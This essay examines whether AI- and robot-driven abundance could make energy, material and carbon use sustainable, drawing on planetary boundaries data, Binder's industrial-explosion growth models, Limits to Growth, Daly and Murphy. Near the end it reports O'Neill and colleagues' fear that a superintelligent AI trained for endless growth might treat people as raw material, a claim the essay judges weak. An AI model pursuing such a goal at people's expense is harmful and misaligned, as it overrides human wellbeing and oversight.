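# Could AI-driven abundance make resource use sustainable? Energy, materials, carbon and the commons

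## Present demand and the planet's limits

AI-enabled abundance is a hypothetical economy in which artificial intelligence and robots do most work, so that goods cost little more than the energy, materials and equipment used to make them. Writers who expect it usually tie it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, with robots doing the manual work. Much of the price of a house today goes to wages for the builders and for the people who made the bricks, drove the lorries and ran the steelworks. Without those wages, a house would cost roughly as much as its energy, raw materials, machine wear and land.

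Some writers conclude that a world with such abundant labour and energy could supply everything people now use without damaging the planet, and could also pay to repair past damage. Judging this claim requires distinguishing between what physics allows, what cheap energy and labour would make affordable, and what people and states would have reason to do, because a remedy can be physically possible and cheap but still never be carried out. The first step is to establish the quantities involved.

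### What the world uses now

Energy statisticians mostly count primary energy, which is the energy in fuels, sunlight or wind before conversion losses. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts world supply in 2025 at 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). A watt is one joule per second, so this is an average rate of 19 terawatts, or 19 trillion watts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) arrived at 655 exajoules, or nearly 21 terawatts, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). The figures differ largely because the Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels, which leaves out most of the firewood and dung that poor households burn. A round figure of 20 terawatts, divided among some 8.2 billion people, is about 2.4 kilowatts each, roughly the power of an electric kettle running continuously.

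Hardly anyone uses energy at that average rate. Dividing the Energy Institute's national totals by population gives about 8.7 kilowatts per person in the United States and 0.85 in India.

Fossil fuels supplied 86% of the total in 2025, and most of their energy was wasted. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's review, Phil MacDonald of the think-tank Ember writes that two-thirds of world energy supply is lost as waste heat, and that an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one. A world that ran on solar and wind electricity could therefore provide today's heat, light and transport with much less than 20 terawatts. Primary energy, the figure most people quote, overstates how much energy such a world would need.

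Electricity is the smaller and faster-growing part of the energy system. World demand in 2025 was 31,779 terawatt-hours, an average rate of 3.6 terawatts, according to Ember figures reported in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Solar panels produced 2,778 of those terawatt-hours, 30% more than the year before. AI is already adding to electricity demand. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024 and accounted for about half of the growth in American demand, but only a small share of the growth worldwide.

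Carbon dioxide is the main waste product. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil sources this year, 0.4% less than in 2025. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, slightly more than last year. The concentration in the air will reach 427.7 parts per million (ppm), 54% above its pre-industrial level. The small fall in fossil emissions is due partly to solar and wind power and partly to the Iran conflict, which cut oil shipments. The project's scientists decline to say that emissions have peaked.

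Materials and land get less attention than energy, though they matter as much to the argument. The United Nations Environment Programme's resource panel estimates that people extract about 100 billion tonnes of material a year, or 33 kilograms per person per day. Nearly half is sand, gravel and other building minerals. Crops, wood and other plant matter make up about a quarter, and fossil fuels and metal ores make up most of the rest. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that farming occupies about 4.8 billion hectares, more than a third of the world's land. About two-thirds of this farmland is pasture.

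### The planetary boundaries

These totals alone don't show whether the world is using too much. The best-known attempt to provide a standard for judging that is the planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009. It identifies nine processes that keep the Earth system stable and, according to Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries*, defines a safe operating space for humanity within them.

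To set a boundary, scientists choose a measurable quantity, called a control variable, that tracks the process. They use the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years of fairly steady climate since the last ice age, as a reference because farming and cities arose in it and nobody knows how well they would do outside it. They then estimate the range over which the danger of large or irreversible change rises from low to high, and put the boundary at the cautious end of that range. For carbon dioxide, the boundary is 350 ppm and today's level is 427.7 ppm. The high-risk zone begins at 450 ppm, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*.

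The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany publishes a yearly assessment of the planetary boundaries. The newest, *Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar and Rockström, 2026, with more than 60 co-authors), appeared in September and lists seven of the nine boundaries as crossed, the same number as in 2025. The table uses the risk zones from *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026).

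| Process | What scientists track | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air; extra heating of the planet | Crossed, high risk |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinction rate; share of plant growth that people take | Crossed, high risk |
| Biogeochemical flows | Nitrogen and phosphorus, chiefly from fertiliser | Crossed, high risk |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals and plastics released without adequate testing | Crossed, high risk |
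| Land-system change | Forest remaining, as a share of original cover | Crossed, increasing risk |
| Freshwater change | Area where rivers or soils are unusually wet or dry | Crossed, increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | How easily sea creatures can form shells | Crossed, increasing risk |
| Aerosol loading | Difference in haze between the hemispheres | Not crossed |
| Ozone depletion | Thickness of the ozone layer | Not crossed |

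Climate change is in the high-risk zone even though carbon dioxide has not reached 450 ppm, because the other control variable, the total extra heating from human causes, is well past the upper end of its range. All seven crossed boundaries are at their worst recorded levels, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026), and only ozone and aerosols have improved over the past decade. The global figure for aerosols can still hide unsafe air in particular regions.

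Fossil fuels are the chief cause of only two of the seven, climate change and ocean acidification. PIK's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) lists deforestation, unsustainable agriculture and the overuse of fresh water as the other main drivers, and most of that results from how people grow food. If clean energy became free and nothing else changed, farmers would go on clearing forest and spreading nitrogen. Cheap energy can help with these boundaries only indirectly, for instance by making it affordable to grow protein in tanks and let fields return to forest.

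Critics have attacked the idea of a global limit itself. In *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* (2012), Linus Blomqvist, Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger argued that six of the nine processes, including land use, fresh water and nitrogen, have no known global tipping point. They held that a single world total for water or farmland is arbitrary, since draining a river in Spain does nothing to a river in Canada, and that it may mislead, since more fertiliser in one place can spare forest in another. The scientists who proposed the framework replied that they had never claimed a global tipping point for every process. They said that a boundary marks rising risk and is set short of any tipping point, and that slow local losses can add up until forests, soils and oceans absorb shocks less well. In a 2015 revision, Will Steffen and colleagues also added regional boundaries for several of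 the processes.

The reply seems right, but it implies that where no threshold exists, the position of the boundary depends on how much risk people are willing to run, and science alone cannot settle that. "Seven of nine crossed" therefore means that seven kinds of pressure have left the range in which anyone has experience of running a civilisation, not that the world has passed seven thresholds. That is enough to make it hard to call present use sustainable.

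### Stocks, flows and sinks

Limits also differ in kind, and cheap energy does very different things to each.

A body of copper ore is a stock that mining depletes. If 1% of the rock is copper, a tonne of metal requires 100 tonnes of ore. At 0.25%, it requires 400 tonnes and about four times the energy for digging and grinding. The price of energy therefore helps determine which rock is worth mining. Cheap energy enlarges the usable stock without adding any copper to the ground, and mining the poorer ore makes a larger pit and more waste.

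Sunlight is a flow. It reaches the Earth at about 174,000 terawatts, some 8,700 times the rate at which people use energy, and collecting it today leaves tomorrow's supply untouched. No amount of money can speed it up, and it cannot run out on any timescale that matters here. Cheap labour and machinery can lower the cost of the panels that catch it. What remains scarce is surface, because crops and wild plants live on the same light, and of course there is none at night. (Forests, fisheries and aquifers are mixed cases: stocks that give a yearly flow so long as nobody takes more than grows back or seeps in.)

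The atmosphere is a sink, a place where waste collects. Land and ocean have taken up 49% of human carbon dioxide emissions over the past decade, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), and most of the rest stays in the air. For an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes, less than four years' worth at the present rate. For the same chance of staying below 1.7°C, it can emit 510 billion tonnes, or 12 years' worth, and for 2°C, 1,035 billion tonnes, or 24 years' worth.

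There may be less room than that. Caesar, Rockström and their co-authors ask whether current models overestimate how well forests and soils will keep absorbing carbon through heat, drought and fire. The Global Carbon Project's data are somewhat reassuring, since the land sink recovered fully in 2025 after weakening badly in the El Niño of 2023–24. But another strong El Niño is now under way, and one recovery is little evidence of how well land will absorb carbon in a hotter climate.

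Cheap energy slows the buildup of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere only if people use it in place of fossil fuel. In 2025, clean electricity sources grew by slightly more than electricity demand, and fossil generation fell by 0.2%. Across the whole energy system, renewables were the largest source of growth for the first time outside a recession, but oil, coal and gas use also reached record highs. Solar power had become cheap enough to meet much of the new demand, but it was still too expensive, or had not had enough time, to displace existing fossil fuel use. Cheap energy also does not by itself lower the concentration of carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere. Someone would have to deliberately remove the gas and store it, and they would gain nothing they could not have had by leaving the work to others.

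### Present demand and growing demand

Whether abundance could make resource use sustainable is really two questions, and a good deal of disagreement comes from people answering different ones.

The modest question is whether the world can sustainably meet present demand: 20 terawatts of power, 100 billion tonnes of material a year, and food for 8.2 billion people. If demand stays at that level, the world has to build a finite quantity of solar panels, batteries, recycling plants and other equipment, and afterwards only replace what wears out. This might still be too expensive or require too much of some metal, but we can list what is needed and estimate the cost.

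The question is harder if demand keeps growing, as it always has. World energy use rose sixfold in the 75 years that the Energy Institute's review covers, an average of 2.4% a year. A quantity growing at a steady rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, so at that rate use doubles about every 29 years. Over the past decade growth slowed to 1.4% a year, which doubles use in 50 years. Even at the slower rate, use would quadruple in a century, and equipment sized for present demand would then supply a quarter of what was needed.

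No major forecast shows energy demand levelling off soon. In both main scenarios of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, it rises until 2050. By 2035 it grows by about 50 exajoules if governments carry out the policies they have firmly developed, and by 90 if they do only what the law already requires, according to a summary by the Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the 2026 edition changed the main scenarios little and puts the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Warming causes some of the new demand. Cooling is set to overtake heating as a use of energy this year, and to account for 40% of the growth in useful energy (what is left after conversion losses) over the next decade.

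Holding the world's energy use at its present total would be unfair without redistribution, because the average Indian would still use a tenth as much energy as the average American. If everyone used as much as Americans do, the world would need about 70 terawatts, even with no growth in population or in American use per person. A plan that works at the present 20 terawatts but fails at 70 would keep most people poor. Abundance would also push demand up, because people tend to use more of a thing when it gets cheaper.

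Optimists about AI hold that the physical means of meeting present demand cleanly already exist and that the obstacle is cost. They expect that once machines do the work, a rich world can buy clean energy, new kinds of food and the removal of carbon from the air. Ecological critics answer that energy is only one constraint, because land, species and the capacity of soils and oceans to absorb waste stay finite however cheap power becomes, and that cheap power also makes it easier to mine and clear land. Economists and political scientists who study shared resources raise a different doubt. They can accept that the remedies will be cheap and still expect too few people to pay for them, since whoever uses the atmosphere or the sea keeps the whole gain and bears only a small part of the damage. The optimists and the ecological critics disagree mostly about physics and prices, so better data could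 bring them closer together. The doubt about shared resources would remain even if the optimists were right about both.

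## The case that AI makes sustainable use affordable

Most of the cost of a solar grid, a desalination plant or a machine that takes carbon dioxide out of the air is labour, equipment and energy, and the equipment is itself made with labour, energy and older equipment. Optimists argue that if AI and robots did the work at every stage, from mining onward, these environmental remedies would get cheaper, and so would the machines that supply the energy.

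Economic growth would make remedies more affordable even if their prices never fell. In *We should install a thermostat on the Earth* (The Roots of Progress), Jason Crawford estimates that capturing all the carbon dioxide people emit would cost $10–20 trillion a year with today's machines. That is 8–17% of world output, which is about $120 trillion, and nobody is going to pay that. In an economy eight times as large, it would be 1–2% of output, a smaller share than the world now spends on its armed forces.

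AI could make sustainable use affordable in two ways. The first is through research, which Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, emphasised in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat until dealing with climate change is much cheaper and much less disruptive. He may be right, but nobody can estimate the cost of inventions that don't exist yet. The second way needs no inventions beyond AI and robots that can do human work. Factories would make the same goods by the same methods, with machines in place of staff. This is the stronger form of the argument because it assumes less, and it can be checked against industrial data.

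### How fast machines could rebuild themselves

The most detailed calculation of this kind is Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of articles by a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder starts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. One entry, for example, shows how many cents of electricity go into each dollar of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project America's steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter account for general readers. Companion tables list the buildings and machinery each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

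Suppose that labour is free, and imagine an economy with a single industry. Its factories cost $1 for every $1 of goods they make in a year. Making those goods uses up 40 cents' worth of them, and replacing worn-out machinery takes another 10 cents' worth. If nobody consumes anything, 50 cents' worth is left for building new factories, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. In symbols,

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *k*

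where *a* is the share of output used up in production, *d* the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and *k* the value of equipment needed per dollar of yearly output.

Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries at once. The equation becomes (*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gKx*, where *A*, *D* and *K* are tables of those three quantities for every pair of industries. *I* is the identity matrix (the equivalent of the number 1), and *x* lists how much each industry produces. Only one mix of industries lets them all grow at the same rate indefinitely, and its *g* is the fastest growth the economy can sustain. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate. Growth compounds continuously, so output doubles in ln 2 / *g* years, or about 0.69 / *g*.

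With American data for 2017 and free labour, *g* is 0.61 a year, so output doubles in about 14 months. The world economy now takes more than 20 years to double. The gap is large because extra factories are of little use today without extra workers to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. An economy that could manufacture its own workers could use nearly all its output to expand.

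Binder's central case is a robot that costs $30,000 to make and works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. It does about $263,000 worth of work a year, or $5,000 a week, so it earns back its cost in six weeks. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but manufacturers make them in small numbers. They contain much the same parts as cars, and Tesla is aiming for $20,000. The robot's "brain" would run in a data centre, where a single server might replace over a hundred workers. The server figure is much less certain, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain vary by a factor of 10,000.

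The six-week payback assumes today's wages, which would fall as robots multiplied. It therefore indicates how eagerly investors would buy the first robots, but overstates how profitable later ones would be. The whole economy would also take longer than six weeks to double. A robot can earn back its price quickly in an existing factory, but doubling the economy means doubling the factories too, along with the steelworks and power stations that supply them.

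When Binder adds the cost of robots and computers, the growth rate falls only from 0.61 to 0.56. Even if both cost ten times as much, output would double in 2.1 years. He then adds costlier mining and fuel, construction delays, and the share of output that people would consume. The table gives the growth rate after each step, with the doubling time in brackets.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance |
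|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) |
| Paying for robots and computers | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) |
| Mining and fuel need twice the equipment | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) |

Binder finds similar rates in the data for other industrial countries, so "about a year" fairly summarizes the middle of the table. An economy would need two or three years while also meeting people's needs.

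On the fastest growth path, construction rises from 5% of this economy's output to nearly 20%, machinery from 1% to 17%, and basic metals from under 1% to almost 7%. The economy would mainly build more of its own productive capacity, and it would protect forests or remove carbon only if somebody diverted part of its output to that purpose. There would be plenty to divert, since Binder estimates that if half of all output went to people's needs, that half would double every 20 months.

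### From today's economy to an automated one

No country has an economy like this now. America has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool makers to start growing at the maximum rate. In the second part of the series, Binder uses a simplified model of 71 industries to find the fastest changeover that keeps living standards at their present level. Electricity is among the slowest to expand, because the economy already makes so much of it and power stations need so much equipment. In the model, electricity output doubles in about four years and again in roughly two more. If people reinvest only 30% of output and new plant takes a year to build, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

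Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction crews. Solar farms and carbon-removal plants need the same steel, transformers and builders as robot factories, so they would probably get more expensive for several years before they got cheaper. Cutting emissions would do the most good during those early years.

In the third part, Binder lets factories change their methods, but only to techniques that someone has already used. Without human staff, firms need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Cheap labour also makes some older methods worth using again. A steel mill of 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed much less machinery per tonne, so it becomes the better choice when robots do the work. Binder's central estimate is that such changes shorten the doubling time to between four and eight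 months.

Part of this gain comes from building equipment cheaply and letting it wear out sooner. Making a machine last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because by the time the machine is old it will be a negligible part of all equipment. Short-lived equipment suits growth, but it makes material use less sustainable because it requires more mining and creates more scrap for each year of service. Cheap robots could recycle the scrap if recycling cost less than mining new ore or the law required it.

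Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate a similar speed in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They divide the process into three stages. In the first, which needs no robots, AI systems use cameras and sensors to watch people work and coach them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make workers twice as productive and firms three times as well run, and that people who had lost office jobs would double the manual workforce. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and the number of robots initially doubles in about a year. In the last stage, very small machines build things almost atom by atom, and the doubling time falls to weeks or days. The evidence for that stage comes from biology, where rats in good conditions can double their numbers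 in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

Their one-year estimate has better support than the rest. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and running plants at night would shorten it. The tenfold gain from coaching is the product of three guesses and doesn't account for where ten times as much ore and electricity would come from. Still, both analyses suggest that output could grow severalfold within a decade of full automation, which is enough for the affordability argument.

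### Clean power slows the machines down

The speed of growth depends heavily on where the energy comes from. Binder opens the fourth part of the series with a table of how long each industry must run to produce enough to replace its own equipment, counting what its suppliers use as well. Electricity generation takes about a month on America's present energy mix. With present-day solar panels it takes 1.6 years, far longer than any other industry in the table. A gas-fired plant is fairly cheap to build and its operator buys fuel as needed, whereas nearly all of a solar farm's cost comes before it produces anything.

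This industry holds back all the others. The economy as a whole can grow at no more than 1.15 a year on the present energy mix, and at no more than 0.48 if it runs on present-day solar. In doubling times, that is seven months against 17. (Both caps assume plants that run day and night and have shed the buildings and services that only human workers need, so they are not comparable with the rates in the earlier table.)

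A solar economy that doubled every 17 months would still grow faster than any large economy ever has. Clean abundance is therefore possible on these figures, but burning fossil fuels would produce abundance sooner. If two equal countries grew at the two capped rates, the one burning fossil fuels would have nearly four times the output of the other after two years. Scarcity would do little to slow its growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, but coal and gas would last far longer.

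To limit warming, the world would have to cut its use of fossil fuels before they ran out. If that use followed Binder's timetable for American electricity, doubling in four years and again in the next two, it would release about 440 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in six years. Only 510 billion tonnes remain for an even chance of keeping warming below 1.7°C. Binder believes that panels designed to use very little material could remove most of solar power's disadvantage, but they depend on technology nobody yet makes at scale.

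Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also expects AI to raise fossil fuel use in the short term, according to 冷眸's *黄仁勋最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of his September 2026 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. Huang argues that AI will then speed up investment in sustainable energy, and that it offers the best chance of reversing climate change. He has an interest in the claim because he sells the chips that use the electricity. The short-term increase is already visible, since data centres account for about half the recent growth in American electricity demand, but the later benefit is still a forecast. In Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), Noah Gordon objects that better technology may not change political relations quickly enough to avert catastrophe, and argues for putting AI under public control.

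### Repairing the damage afterwards

If the dirty phase does come first, the case for abundance depends on cleaning up later. In his essay, Crawford wants people to stop thinking of climate change as a harm to minimise and start treating the climate as something to manage. "Anything that matters to humans should be under our control," he writes, and he compares the result to a thermostat. He rules out cutting energy use because he thinks it would hurt people more than a warmer climate would, and he would like the world to use ten times as much energy.

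He argues that control is feasible because the surpluses of heat and carbon dioxide that cause harm are tiny compared with the total flows, so a small change in what enters or leaves would cancel them. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates nearly all of it back to space, leaving only about 300 terawatts to warm the planet. In the first decade of this century, about 760 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide entered the atmosphere each year, mostly from natural sources, and 746 billion tonnes left it.

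Although the remainder is small compared with natural flows, fourteen billion tonnes is about seven times the weight of all the steel the world makes in a year. An industry that removed it would be among the largest ever built, and cheap robots would make it easier to build.

Crawford proposes three ways to control the climate. Solar, nuclear and geothermal power would cut emissions, as would synthetic hydrocarbon fuels made from carbon dioxide in the air, which aircraft could burn without adding to the total amount in the atmosphere. Other facilities would remove carbon dioxide permanently. Because removal takes decades to have much effect, he would also put reflective particles into the stratosphere, which would cool the planet within a few years. He believes all this could cost less than $1 trillion a year once the cheapest removal methods have matured. For comparison, he cites models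 in which 4°C of warming lowers world output in 2100 by between 1% and 23%.

AI plays no part in his plan. He judges some technologies, such as synthetic meat and making iron with hydrogen, to be decades away, but Amodei would say that AI can shorten the wait. Cheap labour would also leave more room for error, because a system that cost five times the plan's estimate would be a heavy burden on today's economy but a light one on an economy eight times as large.

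But a trillion dollars is less than 1% of what the world already produces each year. If Crawford's figure is roughly right, the world can nearly afford climate control without robots, so expense can't be the only reason nobody has built it. Crawford says his essay leaves the politics aside, including who would choose the temperature and how countries could agree.

### Will it happen, and in time?

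All of this depends on AI and robots that can do essentially every job, which may be a long way off. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems are "not close to AGI" and that no one knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The best robots at that time could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but those skills would not be enough to automate most of the work in a steelworks.

A twenty-year difference in when AGI arrives matters much more for the climate than for whether an industrial explosion is possible. At today's rate of emissions, the world has 24 years before it uses up the carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 2°C. If AGI came in 2050 and the economy then took four years or more to double for the first time, cheap labour would arrive too late to prevent that warming. It could only help repair the damage, some of which, such as the loss of species, is irreversible.

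Partial automation would still help. Binder points out that if people were needed for only one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the last one. This assumes that the tasks take equal amounts of work and that everyone can do the one that remains, so twentyfold is too high. A severalfold increase is more plausible, and it would already make many remedies affordable.

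Others doubt that even full automation would lead to such growth. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". He is right that the calculation can establish only what is possible. A von Neumann rate is a maximum, and an economy may grow far more slowly because voters restrict building or the owners of the machines have no use for so many more. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. It also warned that such forecasts apply economic models well outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, which makes widespread automation more likely but doesn't show whether the models would hold in those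 conditions.

The claim about affordability could hold even if growth were much slower. An economy takes about 70 years to become eight times as large at 3% a year, and 22 years at 10%. Even 10%, which China sustained for about three decades, would make the expensive remedies affordable by mid-century. Slower growth would delay those remedies, however, and carbon dioxide would keep building up in the meantime.

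Binder expects rapid growth because governments compete. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to its neighbours, and if the United States held back while China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, argues similarly in the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He expects that a country like the United Arab Emirates would allow the construction and grow rich from it, which would put pressure on stricter governments to follow.

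This is a reasonable answer to Grilo, but it weakens the environmental case. A government that can't risk limiting its robots while a rival builds them will find it just as hard to limit its use of coal and gas, at least while fossil fuels let an economy grow more than twice as fast as solar panels do. An argument for abundance that relies heavily on competition therefore gives less reason to expect the abundance to be clean from the start. For that, solar power would have to become the faster way to grow, or the competing states would have to agree on limits and keep to them.

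## The case that ecological limits remain

If solar power became the faster way to grow, competing states would build clean economies out of self-interest, and the biggest weakness in the optimists' case would disappear. Ecological critics would still object that a growing economy damages the planet whatever powers it, and that overcoming one limit only lets the economy grow until it meets the next.

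### Growth, delay and overshoot

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) is the best-known version of this argument. The Club of Rome, an informal association of businesspeople, scientists and officials, commissioned it from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their computer model, World3, calculated population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. The "standard run" assumed no great change in how people behave. In that run, mining needed more and more of the world's machinery as the best ores were used up. Eventually too little machinery was left to replace what wore out, so industry collapsed and then population did too.

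A later run resembles AI-enabled abundance. The team assumed that nuclear power made energy so plentiful that people could mine poor ores and recycle most materials, so they doubled the world's usable resources and cut the new material needed per unit of output to a quarter. Resource shortages disappeared and industry grew a little larger than before, but then pollution caused it to decline. When the team also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, farmland ran out. When they doubled crop yields as well, industry grew fourfold, which cancelled the cut in pollution. The model avoided collapse only when people deliberately stopped population and industry from growing.

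Exponential growth explains why such generous assumptions made so little difference. A stock that would last 250 years at a constant rate of use lasts 60 years if use grows by 4% a year, and doubling the stock extends that to only 76 years. A fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output is offset once output quadruples. That would take 58 years if output grew at the average rate that energy use has grown over the past 75 years, and between two and six years in Binder's automated economy.

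In the model, growth overshoots the limits because damage appears late. Meadows and colleagues compare this to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed. Suppose a pollutant takes ten years to cause visible harm. Output growing at 2.4% a year will be 27% larger by the time anyone notices, while output doubling every three years will be ten times as large. Robots would shorten some delays by quickly building treatment plants or replacing a polluting factory, but they could not shorten the years a chemical takes to seep into groundwater or a warmer ocean takes to melt an ice shelf.

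The weak point in these runs is that technology improves only once, while growth continues. If pollution per unit of output kept halving as fast as output doubled, total pollution would not rise. Nobody has shown that this is impossible for a few doublings, though it gets harder as the easy savings run out. In one example from the book, removing all the organic waste from a sugar factory's water would cost 100 times as much as removing 30%.

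Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared four scenarios from a newer version of World3 with real figures for ten variables and found that two fitted best. One assumes twice the resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes unprecedented technical progress and ends in a milder decline, because the technology costs so much that too little remains for farming, health and education. AI-enabled abundance would remove that expense. Herrington explains in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) that the two scenarios hardly diverge before 2020, so nobody could tell which one the world was following.

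*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the World3 model to fit the data better and still projected a collapse in the coming decade, after slightly later and higher peaks. But World3 is sensitive to its parameters and starting values, as *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) notes. The model's good fit so far is also weak evidence of a coming collapse, since simply extending past growth would have fitted many of the same figures.

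### The size of the economy

Herman Daly, an American economist who worked at the World Bank, argued for ecological limits without relying on a forecast. In *Allocation, distribution, and scale*, Daly (1992) distinguishes allocation (how an economy divides resources among products), distribution (how it divides goods among people) and scale (how much matter and energy it takes from nature and returns as waste). Market prices can direct steel to the right uses, and taxes and welfare payments can make incomes fairer, but neither keeps the total flow within what nature can supply and absorb. Daly compares this to loading a ship. Too much cargo will sink it however well the crew balances the load, which is why ships have a load line painted on the hull.

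Most economists would say that correct prices solve this problem too. If everyone paid for the damage they caused, the economy would grow only where the gain was worth the harm. Daly replies that nobody knows enough to set those prices. Ecosystems may fail abruptly, and they may lose more valuable services before less valuable ones.

Cheap labour lowers the cost of production without making the Earth any larger, so it doesn't answer Daly's objection. In *Ecological Economics in Four Parables* (Daly, 2022), he points out that people and their livestock already make up 96% of the mass of all mammals. He also recalls urging the World Bank in 1992 to draw the economy inside the environment in a diagram for its yearly report. The next draft put an unlabelled frame around the economy, and the one after that had no diagram.

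Daly also thought an economy could be too large even if it could last forever. People might take over the habitats of most other species and then do, at great expense, the work that natural systems had done for free. A world with Crawford's managed climate and ten times as much energy use could end up with such an economy. Robots would make the management cheaper without preventing the loss of other species.

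It is hard to say what size is right. Daly admitted that measures of what ecosystems provide are extremely incomplete. Total weight is also a poor guide to harm, because a tonne of gravel does much less damage than a tonne of pesticide. In 1992 he suggested that inflation-adjusted national output was perhaps the best index of scale. That assumes output and physical flows rise together, which the optimists dispute. His argument establishes that some limit exists, but finding it requires evidence about particular kinds of damage.

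### What people do with energy

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, built his own off-grid solar systems and once expected solar power to be a large part of the answer. He now thinks the source of energy matters less than what people do with it. An electric bulldozer, for example, clears a forest as thoroughly as a diesel one. In *MM #11* (2024), a post on his blog Do the Math, he lists some of the things people use energy for: felling forests, clearing land for farms, spraying pesticides, building dams and highways, mining, and making chemicals that no living thing can break down.

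Fishing fits the same pattern. Meadows and colleagues noted that the world's catch fell in 1969 for the first time since 1950, even though fleets were more mechanised than ever. More power helps a fleet catch the remaining fish but doesn't make them breed faster. If the cost of energy helps protect distant forests and deep fishing grounds, cheap energy removes some of that protection.

Murphy accepts that ending carbon emissions would be a great victory, but he expects mass extinction to continue even in a stable climate. Carbon-free energy alone would not bring us back within the boundaries for biodiversity, land, fresh water, nutrients and novel chemicals, and it could make some of these problems worse. For example, energy is a large part of the cost of nitrogen fertiliser, so cheap power would encourage farmers to use more. Cheap power would make it affordable to destroy toxic waste at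 a factory, but it would help much less with chemicals that have already spread through soil and sea.

Cheap energy is therefore dangerous, though not always harmful. Murphy himself says that intent matters more than technology. Depending on its aims, a country could use cheap energy to protect its forests by producing food on less land, or to clear them faster.

### AI in an economy that seeks growth

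*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) applies this tradition to AI. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems act according to human intentions and values. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the economy has the same problem, because it is geared towards growth in output instead of human wellbeing within planetary limits. Companies in such an economy will tend to direct the AI they build towards growth too.

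They expect environmental harm to worsen for several reasons. Economic activity has so far been closely tied to energy and material use, so explosive growth would probably overwhelm any gain in efficiency. People also tend to use more of what becomes cheaper. And if machines took over the work that gives many people a sense of purpose, people might turn to consumption instead. They say most research on AI and the environment misses such effects because it looks at particular uses, such as running a power grid better. More than 80% of the studies in a review they cite describe AI's environmental impact as positive.

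They also fear that a superintelligent AI trained to pursue endless growth might treat people as raw material. This is the least convincing part of the argument, since they don't show that developers train AI systems to maximise national output. The environmental argument doesn't depend on this fear. It rests mainly on the link between output and resource use, and the evidence for that link comes from economies that ran mostly on fossil fuels and human labour. An automated solar economy might break the link for carbon dioxide, but breaking it for ore and land would be much harder, because Binder's fast-growing economy consists largely of construction, machinery and metal.

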